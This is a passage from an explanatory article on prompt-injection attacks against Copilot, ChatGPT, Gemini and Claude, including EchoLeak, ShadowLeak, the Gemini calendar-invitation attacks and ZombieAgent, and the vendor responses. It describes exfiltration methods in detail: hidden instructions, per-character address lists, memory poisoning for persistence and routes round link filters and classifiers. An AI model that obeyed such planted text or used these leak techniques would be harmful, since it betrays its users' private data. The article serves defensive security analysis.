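Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found more problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix and said Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw. Rescana dates the fix to May 2026, perhaps confusing EchoLeak with SearchLeak, a separate one-click Copilot flaw that Varonis found, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

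Outsiders know less about what the fix changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips the rarer links and embedded images from outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep external messages away from Copilot in some settings. Microsoft says it also looks for variants whenever it fixes a reported flaw. Variants can be difficult to find, and EchoLeak depended on one, a form of link that Microsoft's filter had missed.

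Aim Security contradicted itself on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But in its FAQ, *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, the company writes that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped EchoLeak at the first step. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration left most organisations at risk, so few would have benefited from the setting.

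By August 2026 Microsoft offered two protections. Its mail security service, Defender for Office 365, quarantines emails that it identifies as prompt injection, and this is on by default for eligible customers, according to Microsoft's *MC1422060* notice. Administrators can also set a data loss prevention rule that keeps external email out of Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that the rule also covers mail that has already arrived. The rule should be more dependable than the quarantine against a message like EchoLeak's, because it depends on where an email came from, not how it reads. However, it also prevents Copilot from helping with mail from customers and suppliers.

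### Severity and evidence of use

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, in the "critical" range of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high". The record in GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, shows where they differed. Both agreed that an attacker could act over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the user, which gives 3.9 for ease of exploitation. Microsoft rated the impact at 4.7, because it included a small loss of integrity and harm beyond the vulnerable component. The National Vulnerability Database counted neither and arrived at 3.6. CVSS adds the two numbers, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the harm spreads beyond the component:

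1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3, compared with 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5.

Another Copilot flaw, recorded in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), also received the higher score of 9.3. The attack Ravia demonstrates is a loss of confidentiality, because it reads data without altering it. Neither the attack nor the scores support his description of EchoLeak as a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, but did not explain in that statement how it had checked. It ran both Copilot and the Teams service that passed on the data, so it was better placed than anyone else to look for signs of an attack. Aim Labs also knew of no affected customers, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June 2025. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale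 data exfiltration", but neither Microsoft's account nor Aim Labs' supports this.

### Whether "LLM scope violation" is a useful term

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but argues that it needs a narrower name, "LLM scope violation". He uses the term for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was a stranger's email and the trusted data came from inside the company.

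He compares the term to "stack overflow". A buffer overflow is an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and a stack overflow is one that happens in the region called the stack. With a specific name for the problem, programmers developed a specific protection, the stack canary, which makes most such attacks fail. Ravia hopes that a precise name will help developers build an equally specific defence for chatbots.

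Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article in a blog post of the same title, thinks it describes the familiar mixing of trusted and untrusted text and sees no need for a new term.

The term "LLM scope violation" adds little to a description of what went wrong in Copilot. It does separate some attacks from others. When Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give false summaries, they used indirect prompt injection but no private data, so there was no scope violation by Ravia's definition. SpAIware was a scope violation, because a stranger's web page determined what happened to the user's conversations. But Willison's lethal trifecta already separates these cases, since two of its three parts are private data and untrusted content.

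A classifier must judge from an email's wording whether it is malicious, but a mail system can usually establish whether it came from outside the company. A product could use where an email came from to stop outside text from directing the use of internal data, however innocent the text seems. Reddy and Gujral propose a version of this rule, in which Copilot answers from internal sources by default and includes external ones only when the user asks. They write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but their table of defences marks the same measure as failing against zero-click exfiltration. These conflicting assessments are both predictions, because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments.

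The rule would also interfere with ordinary work. Tom might want Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the company's contract, which requires both texts in one context window. Software outside the model would then have to enforce the rule, perhaps by blocking external addresses in the answer. Aim Security also had a commercial interest in a new category of attack, because it promoted its own guardrails against LLM scope violations. It claimed that existing public guardrails did not stop them.

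### Whether EchoLeak was the first

In its broadest form, Ravia's claim is that EchoLeak was the first practical attack that could be weaponized against an application built on a language model. Aim Security was more cautious in a statement Kovacs quoted in SecurityWeek, calling EchoLeak "a novel practical attack". The broad claim is hard to defend because Rehberger had already shown SpAIware sending whole conversations out of the ChatGPT app for macOS in 2024.

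The idea of such an email also predated EchoLeak. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used an email to hijack a test assistant. In April 2024, in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, Microsoft described an email that makes an assistant search the user's mail for messages about password resets and leak them by fetching an image from the attacker's server. The attack was hypothetical, but it included most of what EchoLeak later did. That August, Fortune (2024) reported from the Black Hat security conference that Copilot's close connection to sensitive company information made it especially vulnerable.

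The narrower claim is that EchoLeak was the first known zero-click attack to extract private data from a widely used AI product. Ravia contrasts it with earlier attacks, in which the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious document or page, or the attacker could extract only very limited data. Field Effect, which had no part in the discovery, makes much the same distinction but treats the technique itself as ordinary prompt injection. None of the earlier cases described here contradicts the narrower claim, provided that "zero-click" can include attacks that require the victim to ask Copilot a question, and "first" means the first made public.

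Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak, such attacks were largely considered theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches. EchoLeak worked against a product in everyday use, but only researchers are known to have carried it out, so it was not a confirmed breach either.

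## Malicious documents, emails and invitations in connected accounts

In August and September 2025, three teams published attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini that, like EchoLeak, began with text placed in the victim's own accounts. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* used a document, Radware's *ShadowLeak* used an email, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) used mostly calendar invitations. The data left by a different route in each case, and the route determined who could have noticed or blocked it.

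| Attack | Entry point | What the victim does | Outgoing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer, on ChatGPT | A document with invisible text | Uploads the document and asks for a summary | An image that the victim's device loads |
| ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research | An email | Asks for research on recent emails | A web address that OpenAI's servers open |
| Invitations, on Gemini | The title of an invitation, or the subject line of an email | Asks about events or emails, then usually thanks Gemini | A web address that the browser on the victim's phone opens |

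### AgentFlayer and the trusted storage service

Zenity hid instructions in a document as white text one pixel high, which a person would overlook but ChatGPT could read. When the victim uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the connected Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services. The hidden text included a story about a developer with a deadline, because ChatGPT is less likely to reveal such information without a reason. ChatGPT then wrote the keys into the address of an image, as in Rehberger's SpAIware.

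This is a one-click attack because the victim has to upload the attacker's file, though Zenity calls it zero-click because the victim has nothing to click after the upload. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a zero-click version, in which the attacker only has to share the document with the victim. ChatGPT could then find the document when the victim asks a harmless question about a recent meeting. This is plausible, since ChatGPT searches Drive to answer such questions, but Zenity's post shows only the upload. Zenity also warns that malicious employees could add hidden instructions to every document they can edit and wait for a colleague to use one.

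Zenity's first attempt failed because the image address belonged to a public testing service, and url_safe, OpenAI's check on image addresses, rejected it. The researchers then stored a picture in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's online file storage service, and url_safe accepted that address. Anyone can rent space there, and customers can log every request for their files, including any text added to the end of the address. ChatGPT added the keys to the end of the picture's address, the victim's device requested the picture, and Zenity read the keys in its log. Rehberger had reported a similar gap to OpenAI in October 2024, ten months earlier.

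According to The Decoder, the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. The stolen text has to fit into a web address. A lease from Nora's Drive would be too long, but a tenant's bank details would fit, as would an API key, a short string of characters that may give access to an entire database. Zenity targeted passwords and keys, which the limit does little to protect.

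The Decoder reports that OpenAI quickly blocked the technique Zenity showed at the Black Hat security conference, though the underlying method remained possible. Neither account mentions the attack being used against real victims.

### ShadowLeak and data that leaves from OpenAI's servers

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February 2025, reads sources and writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. Radware tested an attack on a mailbox that held a personnel email, which gave an employee's name and address, and an attacker's email about a company restructuring. The user asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. It read both emails and then opened a web address that contained the employee's details. The attack was zero-click because the user did not have to open the attacker's email.

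Radware needed several attempts to get this far. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. The researchers had more success when they named the tool that opens web pages and asked for repeated attempts, but some requests still went out without the data. They could see what was going wrong because Deep Research displayed part of its reasoning.

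In the version that worked, the email also asked the model to encode the data, supposedly to keep it secure. The model encoded the data before passing the address to the software that opens pages, so any check at that stage would have found only meaningless characters. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

The rest of the email used methods that also work on people. It claimed that the assistant had full authorisation, gave the attacker's server an official-sounding name and warned that the report would be incomplete without the last step.

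A company can monitor its own network and devices, but the data ShadowLeak extracts passes through neither. The employee's browser sends a question to OpenAI, OpenAI's servers fetch the emails from Google's servers, and one of OpenAI's servers then contacts the attacker's. Only the first connection starts inside the company, so a web filter or a monitoring program on the employee's laptop would record an ordinary visit to ChatGPT. The employee would see nothing unusual either, because the chatbot displays no image or link.

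In AgentFlayer, by contrast, the victim's device requested the image, so the company could have found that request in its records. It would have needed to look closely, because the request went to a Microsoft service that many companies use for their own files.

Server-side exfiltration also let the attacker send data to a wider range of addresses. Zenity had to find an address that url_safe would accept, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open. OpenAI was in the best position to add one because its own software made the requests. According to Radware's account of ZombieAgent, OpenAI later strengthened its rules against adding private data to web addresses.

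Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Radware does not explain what OpenAI changed, and its report describes no attack on a real user.

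The researchers believe that the same method would work through other connected apps, such as a file in Dropbox, an invitation in Outlook or a project description on GitHub, but they demonstrated it only with Gmail. They suggest that companies remove invisible text from emails before an assistant reads them, but concede that this would help much less once attackers have turned the assistant against its user. They put more trust in software that continuously compares an assistant's actions with what the user asked for. Radware was recruiting customers to test a product for protecting such assistants when it published this advice.

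### Invitations that controlled other apps through Gemini

Nassi and colleagues put their instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and the subject lines of emails. The attacker needed to know only the victim's email address. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. The last two settings make the attack harder for a stranger, but the researchers expect most people to keep the default. They point out that a jealous partner or a former friend may already count as a known sender.

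Gemini had some protection against instructions that spread from one service to another. A main model planned the work and passed each part to an agent, a helper with tools for a single service such as Calendar or Google Home, which controls household devices. Agents could not start one another and did not share their working text, but they returned their results to the main model. When a user asked about the week's events, the Calendar agent returned the event titles, including the attacker's, and the main model could then start any other agent.

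Most of the invitation titles contained an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks". Rehberger had used this technique, delayed tool invocation, to write to Gemini's memory. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out and the shutters on four windows rolling up in a flat in Tel Aviv.

The paper lists 14 effects. Some stayed within the conversation, such as abuse read aloud by Google Assistant, advertising for an investment, and links that could lead to a phishing site. The researchers also had Gemini delete an event from the calendar and add others. They used Google Home to switch on a boiler and lights and open the windows.

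On Android phones, Gemini could also start other apps. The researchers used this to open Zoom and stream video of the victim, to download a file, and to open a web page whose owner could estimate the phone's location from its IP address. They also stole data by having Gemini write a URL containing private text and open it in the phone's browser. This is client-side exfiltration without an image, so a check that covers only images would miss it.

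In these tests, one request carried the titles of six meetings and another carried the subject line of an email. The paper also describes a worm that would collect contacts from stolen emails and send itself to them. The researchers infer from the email theft that such a worm could work, but describe no test in which it spread. They also did not repeat the memory poisoning and rely on Rehberger's work for it.

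The invitations could persist beyond one conversation without using Gemini's memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classes this persistence as dependent on retrieval, since the instructions may act again whenever the user asks about the calendar. Unlike a poisoned memory, the instructions would disappear if the user deleted the event.

Nassi and colleagues call the attack "1/2-click" because the victim has to ask about meetings or emails but does so several times a day anyway. The attack is zero-click under the definition used for EchoLeak.

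### How the researchers rated the risk

To rate the risk to users, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the security of cars. The impact of each threat is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six marks, each from 0 (very difficult for the attacker) to 3 (very easy). For nearly all the attacks, the researchers give 3 for ordinary equipment, 2 for the skills of a computer science graduate, 3 because the attack can happen at any time, 2 because the attacker needs an email address, 3 for less than a day's preparation, and 2 because users often ask the necessary question:

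(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

Any average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The researchers then look up the combination of impact and likelihood in a table to find the risk.

They rated four threats as critical: the video stream, the opened windows, the theft of emails and the worm. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. They report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, but the paper lists ten out of 14, or 71%. Subtracting a point from any one mark would lower the average to 2.33 and the likelihood to "likely", but the same ten threats would still be high or worse.

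The impact levels are more debatable. The researchers rate email theft as critical because emails can contain sensitive information, although their test took only a subject line. They give memory poisoning the lowest risk rating, low, even though a minor impact combined with "very likely" should make the risk medium, as it does for advertising. Their example is a memory that makes Gemini promote a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter. But a false memory about where to send a deposit could cost the victim thousands of dollars, and a loss above $1,000 is severe on the researchers' own scale.

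The paper also gives a second set of ratings, in which no threat is above medium. Six are medium, four low and four very low. These ratings do not measure what Google changed. The researchers assumed a set of five defences that they had proposed themselves, including confirmation by the user and a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside text. They then estimated that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, months of preparation and detailed knowledge of the defences:

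(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17.

The "unlikely" category ends at 1.2. One extra point would raise the average to 1.33 and return the ratings for the video stream, the opened windows and the theft of emails to high. EchoLeak gives some reason to doubt the estimate, because Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier by rewording an email, without needing a cluster of processors. Nassi and colleagues' tests support the first set of ratings much better than the second.

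### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a June statement for the paper, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, including those involving other apps or household devices, improved its detection of suspicious web addresses, and used a classifier to filter out injected instructions. It also said its staff had rerun the original attacks with many variations and found that the defences worked.

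Of these changes, confirmation matters most against the smart home attacks, because a user who asked only about meetings would now see a request to open the windows. It would do less against the advertising or the abuse, which Gemini could produce without taking any action that needs approval.

The researchers carried out most of the attacks on the live product, although Google called them "theoretical" in its statement. They used only their own accounts, and their paper reports no victims. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, called real attacks of this kind "exceedingly rare" but expected the problem to "be with us for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Google's changes may have stopped the original 14 attacks, but in January 2026 the security company Miggo described another flaw in Gemini that allowed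 calendar invitations to leak private data, as Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* mentions.

### Connected apps that change after approval

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the chatbot's tools, which can change after a user or administrator approves a connected app. The security company PromptArmor tracked the apps available in Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026. According to PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, 931 of 2,517 apps (37%) changed in that time.

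The 37% covers any change to "capabilities, permissions, and more", not only new permissions. PromptArmor counted 86 new permissions, so at most 3.4% of the apps gained one. The real share is probably nearer 1%, because three apps account for 57 of the 86. Slack went from one permission to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox added eight.

New tools were far more common, with developers adding 1,686 to existing apps. Of these apps, 21 could previously only read content and gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Some of the new tools can send messages to outsiders. Google Drive went from 35 tools to 47, with new ones for sharing, overwriting and deleting files. If Nora had connected Drive in April so that her chatbot could look up leases, in June it might have gained the ability to share those leases with a stranger. Whether it would ask her first depends on her permission settings.

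Developers also rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and such edits can change when a model decides to use a tool. A new ChatGPT feature also let developers add instructions to the context window, and 283 apps were using it by the end of June. Most used it to help the model work with their tools. PromptArmor objects to one app, Aleph, because it instructs the model to send feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and that feedback could contain the user's data. Aleph's instructions come from a company the user chose to connect, not from a stranger, but they reach the model without the user having written or read them.

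PromptArmor compared the apps over time but does not explain how it collected the information or how often it checked. The average in its title works out to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the changes it lists by type total fewer than 4,000. The company also sells a service that monitors such changes. Its specific examples are more useful than the average because customers can check them against the apps they use. PromptArmor does not report that any of the changes led to an attack.

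Anthropic warns users that developers can change an app's tools at any time, even after the user has approved the app, and that it does not control how developers' servers handle data. It has reviewed the apps in its directory before and after listing them, under a policy dated 15 April (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic states that "Verification isn’t a security audit," so the directory's label for verified apps does not mean that an app is secure.

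### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, Anthropic and the browser security company LayerX disagreed publicly about who is responsible when two connected tools are dangerous in combination. The dispute was about Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that users install on their computers to give Claude more tools. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to a model. Unlike browser extensions, they don't run in a sandbox that isolates them from the rest of the computer, and some can read any of the user's files or run commands.

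LayerX put plainly worded instructions to download and run a program in a Google Calendar event called "Task Management". It then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event and passed the instructions to an extension that can run commands, and the program ran. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that the flaw affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. An attacker who can run a program on a computer does not need a separate channel for sending data out, because the program can send whatever it finds.

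Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw. It told LayerX that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company argued that users choose which MCP tools to run on their computers and which permissions to give them. A spokesperson added that a victim must have installed the tools intentionally "and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic recommends the same caution with these tools as with other third-party software.

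Roy Paz, who led the research at LayerX, replied that AI companies encourage people to give their products deep access to sensitive data, but do not accept responsibility when something goes wrong. He wants an agreement on who is responsible for securing what. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not dispute the report's facts. The disagreement was over whether AI companies should make their products secure from the start or leave customers to choose safe settings.

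Anthropic is right that most Claude users were not exposed. Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* explains that Claude Desktop cannot run code by default, so the victim must have set up both the calendar and a tool that runs commands. LayerX also asked Claude to act on whatever the calendar contained, which may be a reasonable request if the user wrote the events herself. Paz himself assigned the severity score of 10 out of 10. It describes the damage to a computer with this setup and gives little indication of how many people have it.

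However, Anthropic's comparison with ordinary software covers only part of the problem, because caution when installing software protects people from dishonest developers. In LayerX's test, the calendar and the extension both worked as their developers intended, and the harmful text came from a third party. A user could check both tools carefully and still not expect that, together, they would allow an invitation to run a program. Anthropic wrote the software that lets Claude pass text between the two, so it is better placed than the user to require approval before that happens, at least when the text came from someone else. This would inconvenience people who have turned off such prompts so that Claude can work without interruption.

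Anthropic has accepted responsibility for flaws in its own extensions. Koi Security found that Anthropic's extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes were vulnerable to prompt injection, and reported the flaws through Anthropic's programme for security researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that they were confirmed through the programme as high severity, with a score of 8.9. LayerX's attack was still possible when LayerX published its report on 9 February 2026, but the company did not claim that anyone had used it.

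## ZombieAgent, the attack that joined ChatGPT's apps to its memory

After ShadowLeak, the email attack on Deep Research, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses before opening them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, this was a response to attacks in which ChatGPT added private data to the end of an address. Zvika Babo, one of the three Radware researchers who had found ShadowLeak, got around the new rule with ZombieAgent, which leaked data without altering any address. He reported it in September 2025. The attack could also plant a memory that made ChatGPT repeat the theft in later conversations.

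### The four demonstrations

In the first of Radware's four demonstrations, the attacker emails the user hidden instructions. Suppose Nora asks ChatGPT which tenants have written about repairs. ChatGPT reads her inbox, including the attacker's email, and sends private information to the attacker before it answers her. Like ShadowLeak, the attack is zero-click and sends the data from OpenAI's servers. Radware also built a working version that uses images the user's browser loads, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

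The second demonstration is a one-click attack because the victim has to share a file with ChatGPT. The data can leave by either route. The third also uses a file, but the file's instructions are saved in ChatGPT's memory and take effect in later conversations.

In the fourth, an email makes ChatGPT send the attacker the first few email addresses it finds in the inbox. The attacker's server then sends the same email to each of them. ChatGPT only needs permission to read mail, whereas Greshake and colleagues' test worm needed an assistant that could send it. But the new emails come from the attacker's server rather than a colleague's account, so a mail filter is more likely to stop them.

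To fall victim, each recipient must also have a mailbox connected to ChatGPT and ask ChatGPT about it. If the attacker collects ten addresses from each victim and one recipient in twenty falls victim, each victim produces 0.5 new victims on average, and the attack dies out. If one in five does, the average is two, and the attack grows. Radware (2026) warned in its press release that the flaw could fuel a "worm-like attack campaign", but did not state in its technical report whether the email passed through more than one mailbox in testing.

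Only the two email attacks are zero-click. To plant the memory, the attacker must get the user to share a file once. In announcing a product to protect AI agents, Radware wrote that ZombieAgent lets attackers implant lasting instructions in an agent's "long-term memory or working context" without any user interaction. That is roughly true of the context window, which the email reaches without the victim opening it, but for ChatGPT's memory, Radware's technical report describes only the shared file.

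### How a fixed address can carry data

An attacker can learn a secret from ChatGPT even if ChatGPT may not alter the addresses it is given. He cannot write the secret into an address in advance because he does not know it yet, but he can offer ChatGPT many addresses and see which ones it opens.

Babo's email listed one web address for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. It had ChatGPT find the private information, convert it to lower case and open the matching address for each character in turn. ChatGPT opened every address exactly as written, and the attacker's server recorded the characters.

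The amount of data in each choice can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *N* equally likely addresses carries log₂ *N* bits. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space, there are 37 addresses, and each opening carries

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits.

A 16-character secret therefore takes 16 openings, which together carry up to 16 × 5.2 ≈ 83 bits. ShadowLeak could have put the same secret into one address. The new method suits passwords, names and account numbers, but it is slow for long texts. An email of 1,800 characters would take 1,800 openings. Converting everything to lower case would spoil many passwords, but adding the 26 capital letters, which would bring the list to 63 addresses, would fix this without extra openings.

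A longer list of addresses can also reduce the number of openings needed. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggests that an attacker could prepare thousands of addresses and teach the model what each one means. With 4,096 addresses, each opening carries 12 bits, so seven openings would be enough for the 83 bits. But the model would have to encode the secret in a more complicated way and would probably make more mistakes. Two addresses are enough to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether Nora's inbox contains a letter from a debt collector.

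Rehberger points out that requests can reach the attacker's server in the wrong order, and that a browser may reuse its saved copy of a page instead of requesting it again. The name "Anna" might then arrive as only an "a" and an "n". Babo solved the ordering problem by numbering the addresses, so that the letter "a" had a different address in each position. For a block of ten characters, the attacker needs 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. Covering 16 positions, with spaces included, would take 16 × 37 = 592 addresses.

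Numbering also weakens a defence Rehberger proposes, which is to stop ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session. This defence would interfere with a plain list of 37 addresses, because most secrets repeat a character. With a separate set of addresses for each position in the secret, ChatGPT never needs the same address twice.

The basic method was not new. Rehberger had spelt out a word with images in 2023, and Tenable published its version with Bing links in November 2025, before OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent. In both cases, the user's device loaded the images. Babo showed that the method also worked when OpenAI's servers opened the addresses.

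Splitting up the data also makes it harder to detect, because a filter that checks an outgoing address for a tenant's bank details would find only a single character. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), at eBay, tested leaks of this general kind on an assistant they ran themselves, built on the small model qwen2.5:7b. In 480 runs, a malicious web page caused the assistant to send out private data with a probability of 0.89, even when its reply looked harmless. That rate cannot be applied to ChatGPT, which uses much larger models and has other safeguards. They also found that splitting a secret across several requests made the leak harder to detect.

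Willison (2026) described a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open an address only if the user had typed it, Claude's search tool had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited the last condition with a website that claimed Claude had to identify its user and offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with further links, so Claude spelt out the answer in order as it moved through the site. The site generated each new set of links as Claude reached it, so Paul did not have to prepare hundreds of addresses.

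Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no reward. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages the tool has fetched. An attacker would now have to get the letter pages into Claude's search results or persuade the user to type in the pages' URLs. Willison describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims.

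### Memory first, apps afterwards

OpenAI had placed two limits on combining memory with other features. Once ChatGPT had used a connected app, it could not use memory in the same conversation. It also could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory.

Without the first limit, a stranger's email could have written directly to memory, making the planting zero-click. The second limit would have blocked Rehberger's attack of October 2024, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a public web page. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes how that memory also made ChatGPT count conversations, so that it opened the next page in a series in each new conversation.

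Babo found that the first limit stopped ChatGPT from using an app and then memory, but not from reading memory and then using an app. ChatGPT could also save memories by following instructions in a file that the user had shared.

| Order of events in autumn 2025 | Did ChatGPT allow it? |
|---|---|
| Reads an email through an app, then saves a memory | No |
| Reads a memory, then opens an attacker's address stored in it | No |
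| Reads a file the user has shared, then saves a memory | Yes |
| Reads a memory, then reads an email through an app | Yes |
| Reads an email, then opens an address in it without altering it | Yes |

The attack combined the three permitted sequences. Suppose that on Monday Nora shares a contractor's price list with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file make ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first is to search her Gmail for an email with a certain subject whenever she sends a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second is to save any sensitive information she shares.

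On Thursday she starts a new conversation and asks for a soup recipe. ChatGPT reads its memories, follows the first rule, finds the attacker's email and opens the addresses listed in it, one character at a time, before giving her the recipe. The planted rule makes ChatGPT read her inbox even though her question has nothing to do with email. OpenAI's first limit doesn't stop this because the email doesn't try to save anything to memory, and the second doesn't because the memory contains no web address to block.

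The attacker can also change the instructions without altering Nora's memory again. They might request tenants' bank details in one email and password-reset links in a later email with the same subject. If Nora deletes the first email, the rule stays in memory and takes effect again when another email with that subject arrives. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) states that the attacker doesn't need to send another email once the rules are in memory, but for the first rule this is true only while a suitable email is in the inbox.

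In computer security, command and control is a channel through which an attacker keeps sending instructions to a compromised system. *The Promptware Kill Chain* uses this term for Rehberger's 2024 attack and calls the persistence of its planted memory "guaranteed", because ChatGPT added the memory to every new conversation. Persistence may no longer be guaranteed with ChatGPT's newer memory, which selects what seems relevant to a reply. A rule about checking Gmail might not be selected when Nora asks for a soup recipe, but it probably would be when she asks about her tenants' emails.

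Radware does not explain how the second rule worked alongside the first. The first rule tells ChatGPT to use Gmail with every message, and using Gmail should have prevented it from saving anything for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT may have saved the information before it opened Gmail, or that limit may have been less strict than Radware describes.

Blocking the reverse order as well would have made memory less useful. ChatGPT loaded its saved memories at the start of a conversation, before it was clear whether the user would need an app. To separate the two fully, OpenAI would have had to leave memory out of any conversation that might use an app, so ChatGPT could not have used Nora's saved preferences when she asked about her email. A narrower rule could have let ChatGPT use remembered facts in such a conversation but ignore any saved instruction to use an app. Software would then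 have had to distinguish facts from instructions, and prompt injection is possible because that is hard to do.

OpenAI has since let ChatGPT remember some of what it reads through apps, so the limit Babo found no longer seems to apply to every app. Where it doesn't apply, an email might be able to plant a memory without a shared file, unless another safeguard prevents it. Radware did not test this.

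Radware also showed that ZombieAgent could do harm without sending data out. The attack altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

### The fix and the rule for opening addresses

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that receives reports of security flaws for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and passed the report to OpenAI on 30 September. Four weeks later, after Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

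TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* points out that Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed the flaw. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the December fix changed the rules on addresses, memory or both.

Later in January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a rule for addresses that ChatGPT opens automatically. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address, software checks whether the crawler has already seen that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT can open the page without asking. If not, ChatGPT either looks for another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The document mentions neither ZombieAgent nor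 email, but the rule as described should apply to links in emails as well as those on web pages.

In Nora's inbox, the rule would let ChatGPT open a link to a newspaper article or the council's guidance on deposits. It would stop ChatGPT from automatically opening an address with a tenant's name added to the end, because the crawler would not have seen that address. It would also delay legitimate links made for one person, such as a private link to a signed lease, though Nora could still open such a link after seeing the warning.

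OpenAI chose this rule over a list of trusted websites because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, as Bing's links did in Tenable's attack, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them.

The rule would also block newly created letter addresses like those in ZombieAgent, but an attacker could publish the pages and wait for the crawler to find them. Rehberger notes that anyone with a larger website probably already has 36 suitable pages in the index, enough for the letters and digits. He adds that OpenAI's technical paper on the rule acknowledges this workaround. A numbered list would need several hundred pages, which is still not many for a website. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of the session if the user has entered it in a message. If that includes pasted text, Nora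 could approve an attacker's whole list of addresses by pasting a stranger's email into the chat.

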